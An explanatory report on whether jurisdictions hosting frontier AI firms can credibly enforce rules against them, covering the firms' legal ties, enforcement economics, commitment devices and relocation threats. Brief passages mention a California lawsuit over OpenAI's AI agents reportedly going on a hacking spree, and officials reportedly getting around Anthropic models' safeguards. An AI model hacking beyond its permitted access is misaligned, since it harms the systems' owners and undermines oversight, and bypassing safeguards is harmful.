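# Can a jurisdiction that hosts frontier AI firms regulate them credibly?

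## Which governments host frontier AI developers, and what powers that gives them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of governments host nearly all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the United States federal government has authority over all four. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its main base in London. China hosts other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

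SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, DeepSeek's models were below that threshold in October 2025. The Chinese companies therefore count as frontier developers only under a looser definition than the law's.

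In this report, a host jurisdiction is a state or country where a developer has its charter, headquarters, key staff or computing sites. Such a government regulates its developers credibly if the firms and outside observers expect it to enforce its rules even when enforcement loses it money or jobs. This is hard because the government with the most direct legal power over a firm is often the one that depends on it most. If OpenAI closed an office in San Francisco, for example, California would lose the salaries and the income tax on them, while a distant country would lose little.

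The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI shows both the state's power over the company and its economic interest in it. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. The memorandum opens with his authority over those assets and, a few lines later, lists OpenAI's benefits to California: thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars of economic impact a year and the prospect of more tax revenue.

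OpenAI agreed in the same document to keep its headquarters in California, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. A separate clause allows for a move by requiring OpenAI's nonprofit parent to give 21 days' notice before consenting to one. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), a regulatory news service's summary of Bonta's announcement, describes a stronger commitment, that the company "will remain in California". Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, about a year after the signing.

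### Four ways to host a developer

An AI company can be tied to a government in four ways. The first is its charter, the legal document that creates the company. The state that issues the charter supplies the law on who controls the board and what the directors owe to whom. The second is its headquarters and staff. For AI companies, the staff matter more than the address, because a few hundred researchers may hold most of the know-how. The third is its computing sites, the data centres where models are trained and run, which may be far from the researchers and may belong to another company. The fourth is nationality, which means that a country's law treats the company as its own, at home and abroad. Nationality usually follows from the charter or the headquarters, and only national governments can make use of it.

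The table places seven developers as of late 2026.

| Developer | Charter | Headquarters and staff | Computing sites | Nationality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas, and others | American |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | Rented, in part from SpaceX | American |
| Google DeepMind | England; parent Alphabet in Delaware | London; parent in Mountain View, California | Google's data centres in the US and abroad | British, with an American parent |
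| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Several US states, including Texas | American |
| xAI | Texas (parent SpaceX) | Palo Alto, California; parent in Starbase, Texas | Memphis area | American |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | Mainly China | Chinese in practice |
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | Mainly China | Chinese |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most scattered of the American firms. It merged in 2026 with Musk's rocket company, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the parent as a Texas corporation with its offices at Starbase. The AI staff work elsewhere. CoStar, a property data company, puts xAI's corporate home in Palo Alto, close to Silicon Valley's engineers, and its data centres in Memphis, partly for the land and electricity. CRE Daily's *SpaceX IPO Puts Its US Expansion Real Estate in Focus* gives the sizes: nearly 200,000 square feet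 in Palo Alto against nearly 900,000 across three sites around Memphis.

None of the American companies has its charter, researchers and largest computing sites all in one state. They are chartered in Delaware, where hardly any of their researchers work. The researchers are in California, which has few of the largest computing sites. Only the federal government has jurisdiction over all three. A charter can also be close to a formality. Alibaba's registration in the Cayman Islands does little to weaken Beijing's control over the company, because most of its people and machines are in China.

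Banking law uses these terms the other way round. Bank supervisors call the country where a bank is based the "home" country and a country where it opens branches the "host", so in their usage California would be OpenAI's home.

### How much of the industry is in California

Most figures for the number of leading AI companies in California come from the governor's office, which publishes them in announcements that promote the state. Governor of California (2024) counted 35 of the world's top 50. The count was 32 of the top 50 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and 33 of the top 50 "privately held" companies in Governor of California (2026), which excludes Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly. The small changes from year to year therefore don't show whether firms are arriving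 or leaving. Most companies on any such list also do not train frontier models.

The labour figures are more reliable because they come from an outside source, Stanford's AI Index. California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, ahead of Texas at 8.8% and New York at 5.8%. California's lead is clear but much smaller than the company counts suggest.

Two figures for investment in AI startups support the rough claim that California is the largest single centre, but they are hard to reconcile. The governor's office stated in 2025 that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI and machine-learning startups in 2024. Fan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, a brief for a Silicon Valley business group, puts the whole state's share of American funding for AI startups at 51% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter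 of 2025. The Bay Area can hardly have received over half of the world's total if all of California received about half of the American total. The periods overlap only in part and the sources may define a startup differently, but neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

Tax revenue is a better measure of the state's dependence than any ranking. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, cites an estimate by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office that taxes on stock pay at some of the biggest technology companies would make up about 10% of a year's income tax withholding. Those companies do much besides AI, so the share tied to frontier AI is smaller.

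### What each kind of hosting allows a government to do

Singer and Phillips-Robins name California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers by law. These two have different kinds of power, and Delaware and the states that host data centres have others.

The state that charters a company has a say over its corporate form, and OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case. OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit parent's oversight of the commercial business. Delaware Attorney General (2025) describes a review of more than a year, during which OpenAI gave up that plan under pressure from Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI instead moved the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it (Fortune, 2025). The account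 of Jennings's influence is her own, but the concessions are specific. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the nonprofit's exclusive right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, a duty to put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and advance notice to Jennings of major governance changes. OpenAI also confirmed in the California memorandum that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

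Delaware and California had this much leverage because OpenAI's parent is a charity. A chartering state has much less leverage over an ordinary company. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) describes the creation of a new class of non-voting stock. Chan Zuckerberg holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved it by written consent, and Delaware law required no other shareholder approval. Meta only had to file the new charter with the state.

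Anthropic falls somewhere between the two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. Delaware law makes these arrangements binding, but leaves stockholders to enforce the balance in court. Delaware also depends on chartering companies for a good deal of its revenue.

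Hosting a developer's headquarters and staff gives a government investigative powers over it. A state attorney general can demand documents by subpoena, sue, and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. California Attorney General Bonta's office has subpoenaed and sued OpenAI. According to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and served the subpoena at the end of September. It sued in mid-November, alleging mainly that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The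 state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are the state's allegations, but if OpenAI did stonewall, a subpoena from its own state was not enough to get prompt answers.

Other states can also investigate and sue a company that does business with their residents, but the host's courts can hear a wider range of claims. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a company can generally be sued on any claim, wherever it arose, in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal offices. Elsewhere, the claim usually needs a connection to the state where it is filed. The host also has witnesses and documents nearby, and it writes the employment law that covers the company's staff. SB 53, for instance, protects employees responsible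 for addressing safety risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

Some of California's power does not depend on hosting a developer's headquarters. The state's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's nonprofit, which is chartered in Delaware.

A government that hosts computing sites controls land, water, electricity and air permits. It can delay or block a data centre, or attach conditions before construction starts, when the developer has least to lose by agreeing. Texas tried setting conditions in 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott released standards for data centres amid a widespread backlash against their construction (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta supports Texas data center guidelines*). Meta endorsed the standards but said it already paid the full cost of its data centres' energy and water (Barker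 2026, *Meta gives Texas data center standards a thumbs up*), so its endorsement is poor evidence that they would change what a developer does. The city of Memphis has offered xAI incentives while a dispute continues over the power sources at the company's sites.

Permits cover a data centre's building and supplies, and give local officials little say over which models run inside. But they can affect companies with no local presence. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A permit dispute at a SpaceX data centre could therefore interrupt the work of Anthropic, a competitor in San Francisco.

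A government can apply export and security law to the developers based in its country. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to switch off both models for every customer in order to comply (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

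Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the export controls on Anthropic's models "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. By June 27 the government had partially lifted the controls and was deciding which companies could have the models. OpenAI was under no such order but agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a security review.

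The episode shows that a host government can stop a leading developer's product within days and do the company real harm. It is weaker evidence about ordinary regulation, because the government used a one-off order on security grounds and withdrew it in under three weeks. No American state has a comparable power, and Congress can override state law.

### Governments that are only markets

A market jurisdiction is one whose power over a developer comes from the developer's wish to sell there. The European Union is the main example for American companies. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and generally requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. The representative gives European officials a local contact, which is a small substitute for having the developer itself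 there, as a host jurisdiction does.

A market jurisdiction, where a company sells its product but is not based, can set terms of sale, fine the company for breaking them and, as a last resort, ban the product. Its influence depends on how much those sales are worth to the company, and a company that gives them up mostly escapes it. A host jurisdiction can subpoena a company even if it sells nothing locally, and can protect an employee there who reports a danger.

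The gap between the powers of host governments and those of other governments is widest for models that a developer keeps for its own use. Conditions of sale give a government little control over a model that isn't sold, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models that only their own employees use.

Most governments host some developers and are markets for others. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's laboratory but is mainly a market for Meta's models. California is also a market of nearly 40 million people, and a developer that moved its offices to Texas would probably still want to sell to them. California would therefore lose only some of its powers over that developer.

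## What makes a regulator's threat credible

A government's legal powers change a developer's conduct only if the developer expects the government to use them. A host jurisdiction sets a rule and a penalty before anyone has broken the rule. By the time it has to decide whether to penalize a firm that breaks the rule, the firm may have thousands of employees and customers there, and punishing it may harm the host more than overlooking the breach. A firm that foresees this has little reason to obey. Economists call this a commitment problem because the government would do better if it could bind itself in advance, but it remains free to change its mind.

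### Time inconsistency

The standard account comes from the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). *Rules Rather than Discretion* shows that a government that picks the best available policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that sticks to a rule. Suppose, in one of its examples, that society is best off if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but that once houses exist, the sensible course is to pay for dams and levees. People who want to live there can work this out, so they build, and the government then protects them. A threat to leave the houses unprotected would not stop them, because they know the government would not carry it out.

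An AI developer can reason in the same way. Suppose a state forbids the release of any model that has not passed a safety test, and a firm releases one anyway. A year later, thousands of local businesses depend on the model. Withdrawing it would now do far more harm than blocking its release would have, and a state that weighs only future consequences may leave it on the market.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂, firms' decisions x₁ and x₂, and a measure of social welfare S that depends on all four. Firms choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. A government that makes the best plan at the outset takes this into account. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed, and so leaves out this term:

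(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

A regulator can wait to choose its policy without doing harm only if that policy has no effect on firms' earlier decisions, or if those decisions have no overall effect on welfare, either directly or through what firms do next. With a safety rule, neither condition is likely to hold, because the penalty a firm expects affects how carefully it tests its models, and careful testing reduces harm. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the outset stops being best later.

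The argument applies even to well-meaning officials. Kydland and Prescott opposed giving policymakers discretion, but their reason was "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict between groups. An honest state government that cares only about its residents could therefore still fail to enforce its own AI law. This theoretical result explains why enforcement might be weak, but not how often it is.

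Economic models of crime implicitly assume that a government can commit to the fines and arrest rates it has chosen, as Baker and Miceli (2003) note in *Credible Criminal Enforcement*. When they dropped this assumption, several standard predictions still held, but in some cases the government caught fewer offenders and crime was higher.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was rules that are slow to change and simple enough that everyone can see when an official departs from them. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to see which institutions do this in practice. It found that many different procedures could work as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. Some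 countries could restrain officials only with inflexible rules.

The danger in these cases was that the government would be too harsh. Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* that a water company cannot dig up its pipes and leave, so once it has built a network, the government can hold prices just above running costs. The company keeps operating but never recovers its investment. Governments are most tempted to do this when they face a close election, when the industry needs little new investment, and when courts and legislatures cannot penalize them for breaking a promise. One of Spiller and Tommasi's examples is Azurix, which paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run a water service in the Province of Buenos Aires. It gave up the concession about two years later, alleging that the provincial government had broken its written commitments.

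This evidence applies only partly to AI. The utilities could not leave and feared that the government would take too much from them, whereas AI developers might leave, so a government that hosts them is more likely to ask too little. The same institutions do not necessarily solve both problems, since a court that stops a regulator from demanding too much from a water company does nothing to make a reluctant regulator act. Still, the more general finding that a rule's wording matters less than whatever keeps officials from abandoning it does seem to apply to AI.

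### When a firm complies and when a host enforces

A firm that cares only about money complies with a rule when

p × F > B

The threat of a penalty deters a firm only if pF > B, where p is the chance that the firm pays a penalty for a breach, F is the size of the penalty, and B is what the firm gains from the breach. If a breach would earn the firm $50 million and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

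SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). That is very small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

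Revenue gives only a sense of scale, because B is the gain from the breach itself, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. A company may gain almost nothing by filing a form late, so a $1 million fine would be enough to deter it. It may gain much more by releasing a model early. Suppose that skipping a test brings a release forward by one day, and that the extra profit is a tenth of a day's revenue, or about $18.5 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain. With a 20% chance of a penalty, F would have to be more than $92 million. But F can also include losses from a court order to withdraw a model, or from customers leaving when they hear about the case, and these could be far more than $1 million.

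The value of p depends on whether the regulator discovers the breach and on whether the host then acts. The host's decision has a condition of its own. It enforces when

s × A + R > C + x × T

- s is the share of the avoided harm that would have fallen on the host's residents.
- A is the total harm that enforcement avoids.
- R is the value of the reputation the host gains by enforcing.
- C is the cost of enforcement, such as lawyers and investigators.
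- x is the added chance that the firm leaves because of it.
- T is the value the host loses if the firm does leave.

As a hypothetical example of this condition, suppose enforcement would prevent $1 billion of harm but raise the chance that the firm leaves by 2 percentage points, and that its departure would cost California $5 billion. The expected loss from exit is then $100 million. If the harm would have been spread evenly across the US population, California's share is about 12%, so its residents gain $120 million from enforcement. The state should then enforce if the case costs less than $20 million, even if doing so adds nothing to its reputation. If the harm would have been spread evenly across the world's population, California's share is about 0.5%, and its residents gain only $5 million. The reputational gain, R, would then have to exceed $95 million plus the cost of the case to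 justify enforcement.

The table adds some variations. The federal government's share of worldwide harm is about 4%.

| Who decides | Where the harm would fall | s × A | x × T | R must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | United States | $120 million | $100 million | C − $20 million |
| California | United States, but 60% of it has already happened | $48 million | $100 million | C + $52 million |
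| California | Whole world | $5 million | $100 million | C + $95 million |
| Federal government | United States | $1 billion | $100 million | C − $900 million |
| Federal government | Whole world | $40 million | $100 million | C + $60 million |

The second row shows time inconsistency. When California writes its rule, the full $1 billion of harm is still avoidable. By the time it discovers the breach, $600 million of that harm has happened. Enforcement can prevent only the remaining $400 million, and preventing it is worth $48 million to Californians. Even if California was sincere when it announced the rule, on these numbers it now does better by dropping the case, unless it values its reputation enough.

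The last two rows probably understate the federal government's willingness to act, since they use the same 2% chance of exit as for California, and a firm can leave California more easily than the country. Even so, a national government that counts only harm to its own residents, and not to the rest of the world, can find the harm too small to act on.

California's margin in the first row is small. If the added chance of exit were 2.4% instead of 2%, the loss from exit would cancel the gain. No state can estimate that chance to within half a percentage point. The firm knows much more about its plans than the state does, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness to leave.

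The two conditions also affect each other. If a firm believes that the host's condition fails, it will estimate p at close to zero, and a larger F will hardly matter. A larger F may even weaken deterrence, because a firm facing a ruinous penalty has more reason to leave. A legislature that threatens a $10 billion fine may therefore deter less than one that threatens $200 million and would collect it.

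Reputation can make a penalty worth imposing even when the other terms weigh against it. Firms that see the host impose a penalty will raise their estimates of p, so one case that is against the host's immediate interest can prevent several later breaches. This works best for officials who expect to deal with the same firms for many years. Spiller and Tommasi show that politicians who deal with each other repeatedly can keep to good policies without any formal restraint if they are patient enough, but doubt that politicians usually are.

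Baker and Miceli (2024) argue in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* that a threat's deterrent effect becomes doubtful when enforcers are short of money and offences are common. Two stable outcomes are then possible. Offending can stay rare because enforcers are able to pursue every offender, or it can stay common because they cannot keep up and most offenders are safe. Although there are only a handful of frontier developers, a single case against one of them could take up much of a state office's capacity. If several developers broke a rule at the same time, each might be less likely to face enforcement than if it had broken the rule alone.

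### Firms, residents and outsiders

A regulator can be credible to some people and not to others. Firms want to know whether a breach will cost them money and whether the regulator will leave them alone if they comply. They can judge this well because they take part in the negotiations and know how earlier cases ended. Residents want protection from harm, but many also want the jobs and tax revenue, and they see little of the regulator's work beyond its public announcements. People and governments elsewhere, who have no vote in the host jurisdiction, want to know whether it will act when the harm falls on them.

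A supervisor who privately orders a company to change its practices may be credible to firms even though residents assume that nobody is regulating it. A state that announces a large lawsuit and quietly settles it for a small sum may seem credible to residents but not to firms.

Residents and firms could reasonably draw different conclusions from California's suit against OpenAI at this stage. The suit calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In announcing it, the California Attorney General appealed to residents, arguing that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Both residents and other developers have learned that the state is willing to sue one of its best-known companies, but developers' own calculations depend on the penalty,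 which is not yet known.

A host regulator has the most trouble convincing people outside its jurisdiction that it will protect them. Suppose California always penalised developers for harming Californians and never for harming anyone abroad. Firms would believe its threats about local harm, and residents would feel protected. People in Kenya or Brazil would be right to expect no protection, because California would give their losses little weight. If their governments conclude this, they have a reason to write their own rules.

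### Ways to commit, and what they cost

Governments can make it harder for themselves to back down in several ways, most of which change one of the terms in the host's condition or give the decision to someone else.

An independent agency is a regulator whose head the government cannot dismiss at will. Its officials do not have to balance the state's budget, so they should give less weight to the loss of a large taxpayer. Europe had only a few such agencies in the early 1980s and many by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, attributes the spread partly to governments that wanted to make believable promises to investors as they privatised their utilities. Independence reduces voters' control over the regulator, and it also protects a head who turns out to be too close to the industry. An agency's independence is also incomplete,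 because a legislature can usually cut its budget.

Fixed penalties stop officials from being lenient about the amount, but they don't oblige officials to bring a case. SB 53 limits leniency only in part, because it sets a maximum and lets the penalty vary with the severity of the violation. A fixed sum also deters firms less as they grow. A penalty proportional to the size of the project avoids this problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

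A government can also make its rules slow to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Nielson (2017), in *Sticky Regulations*, similarly argues that the slow procedures of American agencies, which many lawyers see as a defect, can make regulation more certain. But a bad rule then lasts as long as a good one. Chile's 1982 electricity law set prices using a fixed 10% return on companies' assets after inflation, whatever happened to interest rates. David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, treats overcommitment as a problem alongside undercommitment.

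According to Spiller and Tommasi, politicians will choose rigid rules when the disagreement between them is more extreme than the changes in technology and the economy that the rules would have to follow. Early utility regulation fitted this description because the main dispute was over prices and the technology changed slowly. AI does not fit it well, because a rule about a particular safety test, or a threshold such as SB 53's 10^26 operations, could be out of date within a few years. It seems safer for a host to fix the procedure and the penalties and leave the technical standards open to revision.

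If private parties can sue, the host no longer has to decide whether to bring a case. A person harmed by a model does not care whether the developer moves to Texas, so x × T drops out of the decision. People outside the state may also be able to sue, which partly makes up for their lack of a vote. But private suits usually come after the harm, and a developer may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. The suits can also be weak or contradictory, and the prospect of many of them may encourage firms to leave. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue to collect fines, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, so whether a developer pays one depends on a single office.

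California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general. This raises R for the official who decides whether to sue, because a case against a famous company brings publicity and perhaps votes, while any loss of tax revenue is mainly the governor's problem. An attorney general who answered to the governor would have less reason to sue. But the cases that win votes are not always the ones that prevent the most harm. It is hard to campaign on a case about a late incident report, and protecting people abroad wins few votes because they cannot vote in state elections. A new attorney general can also drop a predecessor's cases.

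Courts make a government's commitments more credible by holding it to what it has said. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) traces the stability of British telephone regulation to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. That stability survived changes of regulators and ministers. In the United States, agencies can bind themselves by adopting rules about their own conduct, because courts will enforce those rules against them under certain conditions (Magill, 2012).

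Courts are much better at restraining a harsh regulator than at making a lenient one act. A firm that thinks a penalty is unlawful can challenge it. People who think an agency should have acted usually cannot force it to, since the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that federal courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Where a host is tempted mainly to be lenient, courts help most after someone has filed a case, because a judge then controls the timetable and the state can no longer quietly drop the matter. But litigation takes years, and the models in dispute may be obsolete before it ends.

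### What the two conditions leave out

The conditions treat enforcement as a yes-or-no choice, but a host can settle for part of a penalty, or drop a fine in exchange for changes in a company's practices. Such a bargain may be better for everyone than a trial, but it makes a retreat hard to recognise, since the host can describe any settlement as a success.

Accounts of deterrence that treat the firm as one calculating person leave out its employees. Werle notes in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime When Firms Are Too Big to Jail* that companies cannot fully monitor employees, who may break the law for private gain. A fine on the company deters such employees only if managers pass the pressure on to them. The criminologist Braithwaite (2018) observes that punishment can also backfire, sometimes provoking defiance and making offending more likely. That work concerns crime in general, and a company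 with shareholders may react more coolly than a person would, but a founder who resents regulators could also respond with defiance.

A more serious gap is that nobody can measure the harm that a safety rule for frontier AI prevents. The example set A at $1 billion, but informed people disagree about the figure by factors of a hundred or more. If officials think that A is $100 million, California's gain in the first row of the table falls from $120 million to $12 million, which is too little to justify enforcing. If they think it is $100 billion, the state should enforce even when the harm would fall evenly across the world. Officials who are unsure will probably lean towards leniency, because the losses from enforcing, such as an office closure, are easier to see than a disaster that was prevented.

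Finally, individual officials make a state's decisions, and the host's condition differs for each of them. A governor has to balance the budget and is directly affected by T. An attorney general who plans to run for higher office may care mostly about R. A legislator whose district includes a developer's headquarters has more to lose if the developer leaves than one from a farming county. California's voters elect the governor and the attorney general separately, and in 2026 the governor's office was advertising the state's lead in AI while the attorney general was suing one of the companies responsible for that lead. To estimate p, a developer has to predict what each of these officials will do.

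## The threat to leave: what AI firms can move and what they cannot

A firm that dislikes a government's rules can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book about how customers, members and citizens react when an organisation gets worse. Complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave. A firm may therefore get much of what it wants by mentioning a move it never makes, but it loses most of its say once it has moved.

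Leaving an organization does not always put pressure on it. One of Hirschman's examples is Nigeria's state railway, which ran badly even though its customers could send goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the railway's managers could ignore the lost revenue because public money covered it. Similarly, a company's threat to leave California works only if its departure would hurt the state, which depends on which parts of the company would move.

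### What can move, and how fast

The times in this table are rough judgments.

| Part of the firm | Time to move | Main cost to the firm | What the old host loses | What the old host keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Weeks to months | Shareholder vote, legal fees | Its law on directors' duties | Powers based on staff, sites and sales |
| Headquarters address | Months | Small, if the staff stay | Its courts' power to hear claims from anywhere | Claims connected to the state |
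| Researchers | A year or more | Resignations and delayed work | Most income tax on their pay, employment law, nearby witnesses | Tax on stock pay earned before the move |
| Data centres | Years | Abandoned buildings and power supplies | Permits and property tax | Claims over past damage |
| Sales | Days | All revenue from that market | Conditions on future sales | Claims over past harm |

A charter is the easiest part to move because it exists only on paper. The board proposes the change, shareholders vote and the company files documents in both states. Several well-known companies have left Delaware this way. The directors' duties change with the charter, but the company's taxes and safety duties stay almost the same. A threat to move the charter therefore gives a developer little power over California, which did not issue it.

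A company can also move its headquarters without moving much else. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, and two years later Elon Musk and Governor Gavin Newsom announced that Tesla would have its global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. A developer that did the same could no longer be sued in California over claims that arose elsewhere, but SB 53 would probably still apply to it. The law covers developers that use enough computing power in training, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, regardless of where they have their headquarters. An out-of-state developer could still argue in court that California was regulating conduct beyond its borders.

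Moving the headquarters would not save much corporate tax either. Since 2013, California has taxed most multistate companies based on the share of their sales made in California, wherever their offices are.

A developer can move the chips out of a finished data centre, but not the building or its electricity supply, so the data centre's owner is somewhat like a water company with pipes in the ground. The local government's hold weakens as the chips age, because the developer has to replace them every few years and can install the next generation in another state. California would lose few of the largest data centres if developers left, because it hosts few of them.

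A developer can withdraw its sales from a jurisdiction faster than any other part of its business, but doing so is one of the most expensive moves. It might reasonably stop selling in a small country to avoid its rules. Leaving the California market would cost far more, partly because many of the technology companies that buy AI services in bulk are there. To escape California's law entirely, a developer would have to give up those customers and move its researchers.

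### Why researchers are hard to move

California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival after they quit. The rule dates from 1872. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that it helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology cluster around Boston, where courts did enforce such clauses. Engineers in California could take what they had learned to a new employer, so ideas spread between firms. AnnaLee Saxenian's earlier comparison of the two regions, *Regional Advantage* (1994), gave more credit to Silicon Valley's open business culture.

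Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested the legal explanation in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. Men in California's other computer clusters changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests the cause is state law rather than a culture specific to the Valley. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

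Michigan provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1985 its legislature made non-compete clauses enforceable, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change, and found that they became less likely to switch employers than inventors in comparable states. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that the change also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce the clauses. The effect was strongest among inventors whose work had the most influence. AI researchers may differ from the inventors of the 1980s, but losing the most influential ones would hurt a developer most.

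Because researchers are free to change jobs, a company that left the cluster on its own would risk losing them. If OpenAI moved to Austin, a researcher who preferred San Francisco could join Anthropic without moving house, or join Google or Meta, which are less than an hour's drive away, and OpenAI could not stop them. Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025.

Researchers can also act together. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, as The Markup (2025) recounts. He was back within days. The episode shows how much power staff have over a developer, and that they will use that power for a leader they support. If they shared the company's view of a state's rules, they might follow it to another state together. Their attachment to California slows a departure but doesn't rule one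 out, and a developer can still hire new staff elsewhere.

### How much California stands to lose

California depends heavily on income tax from a small number of people. The governor's May 2026 forecast put personal income tax revenue at $145.6 billion for the 2026–27 fiscal year, according to Sisney's *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*. In a typical recent year, the tax has supplied about three-fifths or more of the General Fund, the state's main account. Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) reported that the richest 1% of residents pay nearly half of the tax.

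Much of the recent growth comes from stock pay. Technology companies give employees units that turn into shares over time, and employees owe ordinary income tax on the value of each share on the day they receive it. The employer usually sells some of the shares at once to pay state and federal withholding tax. The tax therefore rises and falls with the share price.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* estimated on December 2, 2026 that stock pay at ten large technology companies accounted for about 13% of the income tax that employers withhold, or roughly $14 billion a year, and for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far that year. An estimate of about 10% for 2025 used a different list of companies (CalMatters 2026), so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

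The same December estimate left out Anthropic, which had just gone public in a record IPO (Ruwitch, 2026, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*). The Legislative Analyst's Office attributed roughly $1 billion of income tax withholding in November alone to the IPO (Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). That is about 9% of the $10.7 billion California collected in personal and corporate income taxes that month.

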